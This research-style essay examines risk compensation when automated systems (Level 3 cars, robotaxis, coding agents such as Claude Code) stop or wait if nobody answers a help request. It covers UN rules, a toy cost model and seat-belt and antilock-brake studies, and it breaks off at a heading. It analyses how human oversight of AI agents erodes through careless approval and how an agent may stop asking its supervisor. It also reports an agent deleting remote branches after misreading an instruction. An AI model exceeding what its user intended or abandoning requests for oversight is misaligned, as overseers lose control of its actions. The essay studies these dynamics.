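# Risk compensation when automated systems can stop safely without human help

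## How automated systems ask for help and what happens when nobody answers

Risk compensation is the tendency to take less care once a safety measure has made carelessness less dangerous. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, losing some of the added safety. Something similar could happen to people who supervise automated systems. Many such systems do routine work alone and send a person a help request when they encounter something they cannot handle. If no one answers, the system usually stops or waits. Engineers design this fallback so that an unanswered request does little harm. Supervisors who learn this may answer more slowly, stop answering, or approve requests without reading them.

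Three examples of this arrangement are a car that asks its driver for help, a driverless taxi that asks staff in an office, and a coding agent that asks its user.

### The car that asks its driver

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. Under United Nations rules for such assistance systems, the driver remains responsible. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, nobody has to take over, because the car must be able to reach a safe stop without human help.

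Levels 2 and 3 feel much alike from the driver's seat, which is a problem because looking away is misuse at Level 2 and the main selling point of Level 3. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes a BMW 7 Series that offers both, so the same driver may have to watch the road for part of a trip and be free to look away for another part.

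The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep to their lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. A United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021. The regulation originally capped speed at 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes during a safe stop.

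A takeover request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car keeps driving, and its screens close any film or email the driver had open. Within four seconds, the warning must grow stronger and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a safe stop. With one exception, described below, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request began. This minimum wait is the time budget, and manufacturers may allow longer. During the stop, the car flashes its hazard lights and should brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over until the car comes to rest. The car then stays where it is until somebody drives it away, and automated driving remains unavailable until the driver has restarted the engine.

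At 60 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in ten seconds and then needs at least 35 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the figures are about 361 and 163 metres, so the car has to drive more than half a kilometre without human help.

When the car knows of an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation requires it to send the request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. When it meets something unforeseen, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen from a truck, it must send the request as soon as it detects the problem. The car normally has to give the driver ten seconds before it begins a safe stop, but it may begin at once if the car or the automated system has failed severely. Drivers who have learned from fifty calm requests to always expect ten seconds will therefore be wrong in these cases.

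Carmakers differ in how their systems stop when the driver doesn't respond. Hua and colleagues compare the three Level 3 systems on sale when they wrote, from Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW. The Mercedes-Benz system gives the driver ten seconds, then halts in its lane with hazard lights on and contacts the emergency services. BMW's also halts in its lane. Honda's moves to the outermost lane, or to the shoulder if there is one, and Honda has not officially disclosed how long the driver has to respond. A car stopped on the shoulder mostly delays its own driver, but a car stopped in a motorway lane also delays the people behind it and exposes them to a crash, so some of the harm from ignoring the request falls on others.

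Requests are also routine in these cars. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) list bad weather, roadworks, tunnels, merging lanes and nightfall among the conditions that trigger them. They also report that some manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work. At least some of these manufacturers describe the pause as temporary.

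### The taxi that asks an office

A robotaxi is a Level 4 car that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Suppose a driverless car reaches a street where a fire engine blocks one lane and a police officer is waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. The car slows or stops and sends a help request to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless vehicles from a distance. A staff member looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, but the car's own software still does the driving. If nobody answers, the car stays where it is or pulls over if it can.

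The employee who receives this request is not in the car and is not delayed by the stop. It delays the passengers and perhaps the drivers queued behind them. The company also loses fares and receives complaints, but these affect the employee only if the company arranges for them to.

More vehicles of this kind are likely. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by Autocrypt, notes that the rules include vehicles that can operate without a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over. The version for parties to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Vehicles without a fallback user still need help, and a robotaxi operator has to decide who answers their requests.

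### The coding agent that asks its user

A coding agent, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, is a program built on a language model that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. It shows the proposed action in a permission prompt, and the user approves or refuses.

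If nobody answers the prompt, the agent waits, the command does not run, and the files stay as they were. The user loses the time the agent sits idle, and usually nobody else notices the delay. It may last ten seconds, or a whole night if the prompt appeared just after the user went to bed.

Claude Code also has an auto-approve mode, in which a model checks the agent's riskier actions in the user's place. The agent asks the user only after this model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It then waits, since the user might return. If the agent is running in a script, where it cannot ask anyone, the process ends instead.

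| System | Who gets the request | Fallback | Who bears the cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car | The driver | Safe stop, normally at least 10 seconds after the request | The driver, and road users behind a car that stops in its lane |
| Robotaxi | Remote assistance staff | Stays stopped or pulls over | Passengers, other road users and the operator; hardly at all the person who did not answer |
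| Coding agent with permission prompts | The user | Waits without acting | Mostly the user, through the idle pause |

A Level 3 car asks the driver to take over before it stops, so the driver has a deadline. A coding agent is already waiting when its prompt appears, and a robotaxi has often stopped by the time anyone reads its request. People have almost no time to answer these two systems before the fallback begins, so a slow answer prolongs the fallback rather than triggering it. Anyone computing a response rate for such a system (the share of requests answered in time) must first choose a deadline.

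### What people do with a request

A person who gets a help request can do one of five things.

1. Answer in time. The driver takes the wheel within the ten seconds, having looked at the road.
2. Answer late. The driver takes over when the car is already braking, or the remote employee replies once a queue has formed. A late answer still ends the fallback, but some of the cost has already fallen on somebody.
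3. Ignore it. The fallback runs to its end.
4. Approve without reading. The user presses the key that makes the prompt go away.
5. Switch requests off. Claude Code has a setting that disables all permission prompts, which Anthropic itself calls unsafe in most situations.

The fallback protects against late or missing answers, but not against careless approval, because the system treats any approval as an answer and goes ahead. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents did more than the user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of work stored on a shared server. An agent that waits indefinitely for permission would not do this on its own, but it might if its user clicked "approve" out of habit. A high response rate can therefore hide careless approval, the worst of the five reactions. By Anthropic's count, users accept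 93% of prompts, but that figure does not show how carefully they read them.

Cars, unlike ordinary permission prompts, have some protection against people who respond without paying attention. Under the United Nations regulation, taking hold of the wheel does not by itself answer a takeover request. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also end automated driving by steering or braking firmly enough.

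Switching requests off is harder in a car. The same regulation requires manufacturers to guard against tampering and foreseeable misuse, which suggests that its drafters expected some drivers to try. Staff at a robotaxi company can't switch requests off, but the company can get much the same result by letting the software proceed without requesting help in more cases.

### Why people fail to answer

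If four drivers each let a takeover request run out, the car's log has the same entry for all of them: request sent, no response, safe stop.

The first driver heard the warning but decided to finish writing a message because the car would stop by itself. This is risk compensation, and it may not be a mistake from the driver's point of view if the message matters and the stop is harmless. It becomes a problem when the stop is more dangerous than the driver thinks, or when it harms other people.

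The second driver has had a year of faultless trips and no longer glances at the road or the instruments. When the request comes, this driver doesn't know what is happening outside and spends the ten seconds trying to work it out. This is complacency, or checking a system too little because it has been reliable. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe it as reduced vigilance and over-reliance on the automation. Complacency is easy to confuse with risk compensation because both follow from a system that works well. But a complacent driver expects nothing to go wrong, whereas a compensating driver accepts that something may and counts on the fallback to deal with it.

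The third driver has heard the same chime forty times this month, nearly always for something trivial, and no longer notices it. This is habituation, which means reacting less to a signal because it comes often and rarely matters. It doesn't depend on any belief about safety, and it can happen even when the system has no fallback if the alarm is ignored.

The fourth driver doesn't answer because they are asleep. Studies that Hua and colleagues collected also record people leaving the driver's seat or using the car while drunk. Incapacity differs from the other causes because the driver cannot answer, whatever the incentives, even though the earlier choice to lie back and close their eyes may have been risk compensation. The United Nations regulation treats this case separately. The car must look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and must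 warn the driver if it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without effect, the car must issue a takeover request. So up to 45 seconds can pass between the last adequate signs of an available driver and the request, and at least ten more before the car begins to stop.

Each cause has counterparts outside the car. A remote employee who is busy with another vehicle and a programmer who has gone home are both incapacitated in the sense that neither is available to answer. The approval fatigue that Anthropic describes, in which people stop paying attention after many clicks, looks mostly like habituation. But a user is compensating if they approve every edit because version control keeps earlier versions and makes bad changes easy to reverse. That user is relying on the undo function, not on the agent's willingness to wait.

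It matters why a request goes unanswered, because a remedy for one cause can be useless or harmful for another. Making the stop less pleasant, or charging for it, gives a compensating driver a reason to answer but does nothing for a sleeping one. Louder and more frequent warnings may wake the sleeping driver but make everyone else more habituated to them. A complacent supervisor needs a more accurate estimate of how often the system errs, which a compensating supervisor may already have. The natural remedy for habituation is to send fewer unnecessary requests. Incapacity requires monitoring, or a second person who can take the request.

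In principle, a designer can distinguish risk compensation from habituation and complacency by changing only the fallback. Suppose a manufacturer replaced a stop in the lane with a smooth exit to the shoulder and told drivers about it, but kept the car's reliability and its requests for help the same, including how often it made them. If drivers compensate for the lower risk, they should answer more slowly and less often. Habituation gives no reason to expect a change, and neither does complacency, unless the improved stop makes drivers think better of the automation in general.

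That prediction matters beyond cars. Some proposals for safe AI agents have the agent ask a human whenever it is uncertain what people want, and otherwise do nothing harmful. If a single request goes unanswered, the worst result is a delay. But if people stop answering, the agent sits idle and is of little use to whoever is paying for it. The obvious way to get it working again is to let it act without asking, which also removes the harmless default. A fallback that is safe every time it runs can therefore still lead people, over time, to remove the supervision it was meant to support.

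To find out whether a more dependable fallback makes people less attentive, and by how much, researchers can give the same people the same requests, make the fallback more dependable, and measure whether they answer more slowly, answer less, or approve with less thought. Some loss of attention would not by itself make the fallback a bad idea. The offset, meaning the share of the expected safety gain lost to the change in behavior, matters more. An offset of a tenth would call for a very different design from an offset of nine tenths.

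## Working out when ignoring a request pays

A driver who lets a takeover request run out to finish a message accepts one drawback to avoid another. A small model can show when this makes sense, and for whom. The model's numbers are invented to illustrate how its parts interact and are not estimates for any real car, robotaxi or coding agent.

A supervisor receives one help request and can answer it or ignore it. The model has five quantities:

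- c is the attention cost of answering. It differs from one request to the next and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. A driver looking out of the window has a c near 0, and a driver in the middle of an urgent message has one near 20.
- h is the harm that remains even when the supervisor answers, for instance from a clumsy takeover. It is always 1.
- q is the probability that the fallback works if nobody answers.
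- s is the cost of a fallback that works, such as arriving late after a safe stop. It is 5.
- L is the harm if the fallback fails, such as a crash. It is 100.

The supervisor knows all five and picks the cheaper option, which means answering when

c + h < q·s + (1 − q)·L

The right-hand side is the expected harm from ignoring the request. If q is 0.9, that harm is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. Subtracting h leaves 13.5, so the supervisor answers a request whenever the effort of attending to it is less than 13.5, which is true of 67.5% of requests. The average harm per request is then 0.675 × 1 + 0.325 × 14.5, or about 5.4. The same steps for a worse and a better fallback give the other rows of the table.

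| Chance that the fallback works (q) | Expected cost of ignoring | Response rate | Harm | Attention cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 100% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 67.5% | 5.4 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 5.95 | 24.75% | 4.7 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

(Harm, attention and total are averages per request. Rounding makes the middle row look a tenth out.)

When the fallback works half the time, ignoring a request is so dangerous that the supervisor answers every one, and harm stays at 1.0. When it works 90% of the time (q = 0.9), harm is more than five times as large. Yet the combined burden of harm and attention is lower, because the attention saved by ignoring requests outweighs the extra harm.

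As the fallback improves, harm rises to a peak of 6.0, when q is about 0.94 and the supervisor answers half the requests, and then declines. But even a perfect fallback leaves it at 4.2, well above the 1.0 of the poor one, because each safe stop still counts as a harm of 5 and the supervisor now accepts many of them. The kind of harm also changes. The fallback fails on 3.25% of all requests at q = 0.9 and on 0.75% at q = 0.99. When the fallback is perfect, it never fails and nearly all the remaining harm is delay. A designer who cares mainly about crashes should therefore count failed fallbacks separately from completed stops.

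Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, derives a similar curve for people who review an algorithm's advice. In his model, a reviewer can make the effort to check, which guarantees a correct decision, or rely on the algorithm without effort. The reviewer makes no mistakes if the advice is useless, because they check every case, or if it is perfect, because they don't need to check. Between the two, the reviewer sometimes trusts advice that is wrong. He then had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each with the help of an algorithm, whose quality he varied at random and disclosed to them. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on the résumés and were less accurate than those with the worse one. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it provides little evidence of its size for help requests, because he varied the quality of advice and not of a fallback.

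The model also gives a value for the offset. If engineers raised q from 0.9 to 0.99 and the supervisor kept answering 67.5% of requests, harm would fall from 5.4 to 2.6. But the supervisor answers fewer requests, so harm falls only to 4.7, and the change in behavior cancels about three quarters of the expected gain. The supervisor's total cost still nearly halves. The offset can't be calculated for the earlier step, from 0.5 to 0.9, because the supervisor was already answering every request. A better fallback had no harm to prevent and could only lead the supervisor to answer less.

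### Why a better fallback cannot hurt someone who pays for everything

The total cost falls in every row of the table, and it would fall with other numbers too, because the supervisor can always keep the old rule. Take the supervisor who answers when c is below 13.5, and let q rise from 0.9 to 0.99. Under the old rule, answered requests would cost the same as before and ignored ones would cost less, so the total would drop from 9.9 to 7.2. A well-informed supervisor will change the rule only if doing so lowers the total further, and the best new rule lowers it to 5.3.

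A small improvement in the fallback changes the supervisor's decision only on requests where answering and ignoring were almost equally good, so the change in behavior hardly affects the total. Economists call this an envelope argument. Nearly all the benefit comes from requests the supervisor was already ignoring. Near q = 0.9, the supervisor ignores 32.5% of requests, and each extra percentage point of reliability saves 0.95 on each of those, or about 0.31 averaged over all requests.

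So a falling response rate is not by itself evidence that something has gone wrong. But this argument assumes that the supervisor bears all the negative consequences and knows how well the fallback works.

### When other people pay for the stop

Insurance economists call this kind of behavior moral hazard. Someone with insurance against a loss has less reason to prevent it, because the insurer will bear part of it. A fallback likewise limits how much people lose by being careless. Insurance can still be worth having even though it changes behavior. *Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* notes that health insurance clearly changes what people do, but that it is unclear when those changes are bad for society. In the model so far, they are not bad for anyone, because the supervisor bears the loss from every stop.

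Suppose that each completed safe stop also imposes a cost of 15 on other people, perhaps by delaying the drivers behind. The supervisor ignores this cost and behaves as before. Adding it to the totals reverses their order, giving 11.0 at q = 0.5, 14.3 at 0.9 and 16.5 at 0.99. The most dependable fallback now has the highest total cost, because 74% of requests end in a stop, and other people bear part of the cost of each one.

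The fallback with q = 0.99 is an improvement on the one that works half the time only if each stop costs others less than about 7.6. For q = 0.9, the limit is about 3.6. If the supervisor had to pay the whole 20 for each stop, they would answer at least 99% of requests in either case, and the total would return to about 11.0. This is the economic case for charging people who ignore requests.

Robotaxi staff are an extreme case because they bear hardly any of these consequences themselves. Unless their employer rewards them for answering requests, they gain nothing by doing so, however good or bad the fallback is. Improving the fallback may then have little effect on their behavior, although it could still lead the employer to hire fewer of them.

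To reward care, an employer must also be able to observe it. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) separates the case where an insurer can observe a customer's care from the case where it cannot. Help requests fit both cases in part, because a log shows whether somebody answered but usually not how carefully. Paying by response rate would therefore reward careless answers too.

### When the supervisor is wrong about the fallback

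Suppose the fallback works 90% of the time but the supervisor believes it works 99% of the time. They answer only 24.75% of requests, as they would if their belief were true, and each ignored request leads to an average loss of 14.5 instead of the 5.95 they expect. Their total loss is 11.8, compared with 9.9 for a supervisor who knows the true rate and 11.0 for one who has a much worse fallback and knows it.

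The opposite mistake, treating a 99% fallback as a 90% one, also loses 1.8 per request. The cautious supervisor's loss comes from unnecessary attention, but the overconfident supervisor's comes from harm, because the fallback fails on 7.5% of requests instead of 3.25%. Supervisors can also become overconfident easily. If the fallback actually works 90% of the time, a supervisor who ignores ten requests has a 35% chance of seeing no failures.

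People don't always overestimate how much a safety device helps, though. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) gave 200 people cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The users thought the new lighters were safer, but the study found no clear-cut evidence that they overestimated the improvement.

A supervisor who is right to ignore requests that a fallback covers can also get into the habit of ignoring requests that it doesn't cover. A driver whose car offers both Level 2 and Level 3 might become used to ignoring requests at Level 3 and do the same at Level 2. In the model, suppose the fallback has q = 0.99 for most requests but doesn't exist for the rest, so ignoring one of those loses 100. A supervisor who answers both kinds at the same 24.75% rate loses an average of 76 on each uncovered request. If 8% of requests are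 uncovered, these losses cancel the fallback's advantage over the one that works half the time.

Medicine bottles are the classic example of such a spillover. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. *The Lulling Effect* (1984) found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings but an upward shift in the trend for other painkillers, apparently because parents had become less careful with such medicines in general. The economist Viscusi, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, lists spillover alongside weaker precautions and mistaken beliefs about the risk, but says he can't separate the regulation's effect from other changes in behavior during the 1970s. The caps may well have saved lives overall. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, cites reductions of nearly 45% in fatal medication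 poisonings among children under five after such packaging was introduced.

### Why the agent may stop asking

So far the requests have arrived regardless of what the supervisor does. But asking also has a cost for the system that asks: it spends time writing the question, or holds up other work. Suppose that each request costs the agent 2, and that the agent benefits only if somebody answers, since the harm then drops from the expected cost of the fallback to h. Its expected gain, before subtracting the 2, is

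response rate × (expected cost of ignoring − h)

At q = 0.9 this is 0.675 × 13.5 = 9.1, so asking is worthwhile. At q = 0.99 it is 0.2475 × 4.95 = 1.2, which is less than 2, so the agent stops asking and goes straight to the fallback.

Both factors have shrunk, but the agent stops asking because the supervisor answers too few requests. If the supervisor still answered every request at q = 0.99, the gain would be 4.95 and the agent would keep asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor answers at least about 40% of requests, and it answers less than 25%.

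A real agent would have to estimate the response rate from its own record, which can mislead it into giving up on requests. At q = 0.9, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor answers at least about 15% of requests. Suppose the supervisor has just been on leave and answered two of the agent's last twenty. The agent concludes that asking isn't worthwhile. The supervisor returns, ready to answer two requests in three, but the agent never finds out because it has stopped sending them. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), too, the agent has to ask in a given round to see whether the human was willing to oversee it. To discover that the response rate has risen, the agent must occasionally send a request even when its own estimate suggests that doing so is a waste of effort.

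Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable has customer-service agents whose thresholds for involving a human can change when staffing is tight. In their own model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records or ask a person. In one worked example, the agent asks at once if notifying the person costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. However, the probability that the person is available stays fixed however the agents behave, so the feedback described here can't arise in the model.

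Wang and colleagues also warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask for help. They show that an agent with other tasks may do best to ask early and work on them while it waits. A drop in requests is also a poor sign of competence in the feedback loop, because an agent that has given up on its supervisor produces the same log as one that has learned to manage alone.

At q = 0.99 the agent saves 0.8 per request by not asking, but the supervisor's cost rises from 5.3 to 5.95 because they lose the chance to answer when doing so takes little attention. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent either acts or asks at each step, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The paper proves that this conflict can't occur if two conditions hold: if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the human can't lose by it. The first condition is that whenever either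 player gains by changing their own behavior, a single shared measure rises by the same amount. The second is that deferring to the human has a cost. The invented example fails the first condition because the agent ignores the supervisor's attention costs and the supervisor ignores the agent's cost of asking.

The Oversight Game also has a less cautious default than a permission prompt. A permission prompt blocks the action until the human approves it, so the agent sits idle if its supervisor stops paying attention. In the game, the proposed action goes ahead if the agent asks and the human merely trusts it, so an inattentive supervisor leaves the agent unsupervised.

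### An agent that assumes somebody will answer

Some theoretical work on safe AI assumes that the human will answer. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that is unsure which of many models of the world is correct. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of these models predicts. It then follows the plan whose worst outcome is best.

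Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent compares its own worst-case value with a plausible guess at the value the mentor could achieve. If the mentor's value is higher by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It must also do so whenever all its plans have a worst-case value of zero.

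They prove three things about this agent. In the long run it does at least as well as its mentor. The probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. And a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a kind that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to describe that event. The probability that this last guarantee holds is at least

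1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w)

where β is the share of belief that the agent covers, w is the weight it gave the true model at the start, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, so does the guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter assume throughout that the agent can defer to the mentor at any step without penalty, and that the mentor will always then choose the action. These assumptions are harmless if the mentor is software, but a human mentor would have to keep answering for as long as the agent kept asking, and the proofs give no finite limit on how long that might be.

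When every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent has found nothing it can trust, and in the proof it avoids disaster by handing the decision to the mentor. If the mentor is asleep, a designer would naturally have the agent wait. But if waiting is one of the agent's possible actions, its worst-case value is also zero, so the theorem doesn't show that waiting is safe. The designer needs a separate argument for that, like the one engineers make to show that a car can stop in its lane.

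In Cohen and Hutter's theory, the agent makes fewer requests because it has learned enough to match its mentor. The agent in the invented example's feedback loop also makes fewer requests, but it does so because nobody replies, and it may have learned nothing.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is careless approval. Harm falls to 1 as soon as the supervisor responds, whether or not they have understood the problem. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person will accept an AI's advice without working out the answer themselves when the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is the effort of working it out, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. With an effort of 2 and a reward and penalty of 10 each, someone who would be right 90% of the time accepts advice that is right only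 80% of the time. If the model included careless approval, harm could rise even while the response rate stayed at 100%.

The quality of answers may also change over time. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents adopt shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests. If supervisors lose the ability to judge an agent's work, h rises, and answering becomes less worthwhile even if the fallback stays the same.

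Real supervisors also don't weigh the trade-offs at every request. The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI, much as the model assumes. But some noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less, and one started verifying things again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Checking less without noticing is closer to complacency than to a calculated risk, and the model doesn't account for it, or for habituation or a sleeping driver.

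The model also covers only one request at a time. When several agents share a supervisor, answering one keeps the others waiting. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two agents need a reply from the same manager before they can continue, and the manager is available half the time. The agent whose question comes second waits two extra periods on average. For a supervisor with a long queue, c is therefore too low, because it leaves out the delay each answer causes for other agents.

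Finally, c is assumed to be unrelated to how dangerous the situation is, but in practice the two may rise together. Roadworks in heavy rain make it harder for a driver to take over and may also make the car's own stop more likely to fail. A supervisor who skips the requests that are hardest to answer may then be skipping those where the automatic stop is most likely to fail, and an average q of 0.99 would make that choice look safer than it is.

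## Judging how much compensation to expect from earlier safety devices

In the model, one improvement to a fallback had an offset of about three quarters, but the numbers were invented. Cars have had safety devices long enough for researchers to estimate real offsets. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about whether drivers' behavior cancels a little, most or all of the benefit.

### The dispute over car safety rules

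In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the American car safety rules of the 1960s had made no difference to the road death rate. The rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. According to Vrolix's *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), Peltzman used earlier accident records to project how many deaths to expect, allowing for alcohol, speed, income and the number of young drivers. He also reported that some of the burden had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents causing property damage had become more common.

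Peltzman argued that a safer car makes "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness, less dangerous for the driver, so drivers choose more of it. A driver can then go faster and still be safer than before, while pedestrians face the extra speed without the extra protection. The theory doesn't predict how much of the safety benefit riskier driving will offset, but Peltzman interpreted the data as showing that it offset all of it.

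This reading depends heavily on the projection, because anything else that pushed deaths up after 1965 would look like an offset. Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Vrolix reports that they found some offsetting behavior in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too little to cancel the fall in deaths inside cars.

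Wilde (2011), the psychologist behind risk homeostasis theory, makes the stronger claim in *Safety Incentive Programmes* that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. He argues that if a new cigarette were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many. On this theory, people always offset the full benefit of a safety measure in the long run, unless it changes how much risk they want to take.

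The standard example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. Wilde argues that drivers were careful until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. The Swedish case is good evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but poor evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. The switch didn't make the roads permanently safer, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old accident rate once drivers got used to the change.

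Critics also complain that the theory is hard to test. Elvik, whose objections Vrolix summarizes, points out that Wilde doesn't explain in detail how people set their target or how to measure it. If accidents fall permanently after a new safety measure, a defender can always reply that the target must have fallen too. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, which is a pattern of behavior such as standing closer to somebody in a mask, from risk homeostasis, which is a proposed psychological mechanism behind it. The study found that compensation was at best partial.

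The choice of denominator also matters. Wilde accepts that accidents per kilometre fell greatly during the twentieth century, but says that accidents per head did not, because people drove more. Similarly, if a company halved the harm per help request and then deployed twice as many vehicles, the total harm would stay the same.

### What happened after seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws provide a better test than the rules of the 1960s because each law took effect on a known date and engineers know roughly how much a belt protects people. Vrolix cites estimates that wearing one cuts the risk of death for people in the front seats by 40–50%.

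Britain's seat belt law took effect at the end of January 1983. Harvey and Durbin (1986) analyzed monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and found that casualties fell 23% among car drivers, but deaths rose 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They thought compensation might explain the increases but did not rule out other causes.

Evans and Graham (1991) examined all 50 American states from 1975 to 1987. Deaths inside cars fell by about 8% after seat-belt laws, roughly what engineers had predicted, and Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. If compensation was the cause, the increases should be larger in states with strict enforcement, where the law should have led more people to wear belts.

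These percentages apply to smaller groups, so they amount to fewer deaths. As an invented example, suppose 75 of every 100 road deaths are car occupants, 15 are pedestrians, 8 are motorcyclists and 2 are cyclists. The law would then prevent six deaths inside cars and cause about two outside them, so a little under a third of the saving would be lost.

In New Zealand, Garbacz (1991) found that belt use had about half the effect on all road deaths that it had on deaths inside cars. Vrolix takes this as a sign that riskier driving offset some of the benefit. But some of Garbacz's models measured proportional changes, and in those the effect on all deaths would be smaller even if nobody drove differently. If belts prevent 20% of occupant deaths and occupants make up 70% of all deaths, the total falls by 14%.

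In one of the better-known later studies, Cohen and Einav (2003) found less compensation. They used data on how many people in each American state actually wore seat belts, and allowed for the possibility that people buckle up more where driving is more dangerous. They found that belts saved fewer lives than the US government had estimated, but found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless.

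Individual drivers do sometimes change their behavior, though. Janssen (1994) asked Dutch drivers who normally went without a seat belt to wear one on a 105 km motorway route, and they drove faster. In a follow-up, new wearers still drove faster and were also more inclined to follow closely. In an earlier go-kart experiment, people who first drove without a belt sped up after putting one on. In ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, one of the experimenters is convinced that risk compensation is real but says it doesn't cancel the benefits of protection. But researchers who compared drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland's belt law found no change in speed or following distance.

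### Antilock brakes in Munich taxis

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. They work well on a test track, but Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that their effect on crashes in ordinary traffic is less clear.

The best-known test took place in a Munich taxi fleet. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. The cars were otherwise identical, according to Vrolix. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

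The taxis with antilock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often forced other road users to take sudden evasive action. In another year of data, accident rates were again similar overall, but the taxis with antilock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

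This is stronger evidence of compensation than any of the seat-belt totals, because the researchers measured how people drove as well as how often they crashed. It is weaker evidence that compensation cancelled the whole safety benefit, because a small trial could easily miss a modest one. With two fleets of equal size, a trial needs about 2,800 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 10%.

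A crash total can also stay the same for reasons other than carelessness. Evans and Gerrish (1996) studied collisions between two vehicles in five American states. On wet roads, cars with antilock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, most likely because they stop in a shorter distance than the cars behind them. On dry roads, cars with antilock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving vehicle in front, which looks more like compensation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* attributes the lack of an overall benefit to changes in drivers' behavior, but the wet-road figures show that behavior can't be the only cause.

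Selection bias makes studies of ordinary car owners even harder to interpret. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, yet neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers traded the added safety for faster trips.

### Adaptive cruise control and missed signals

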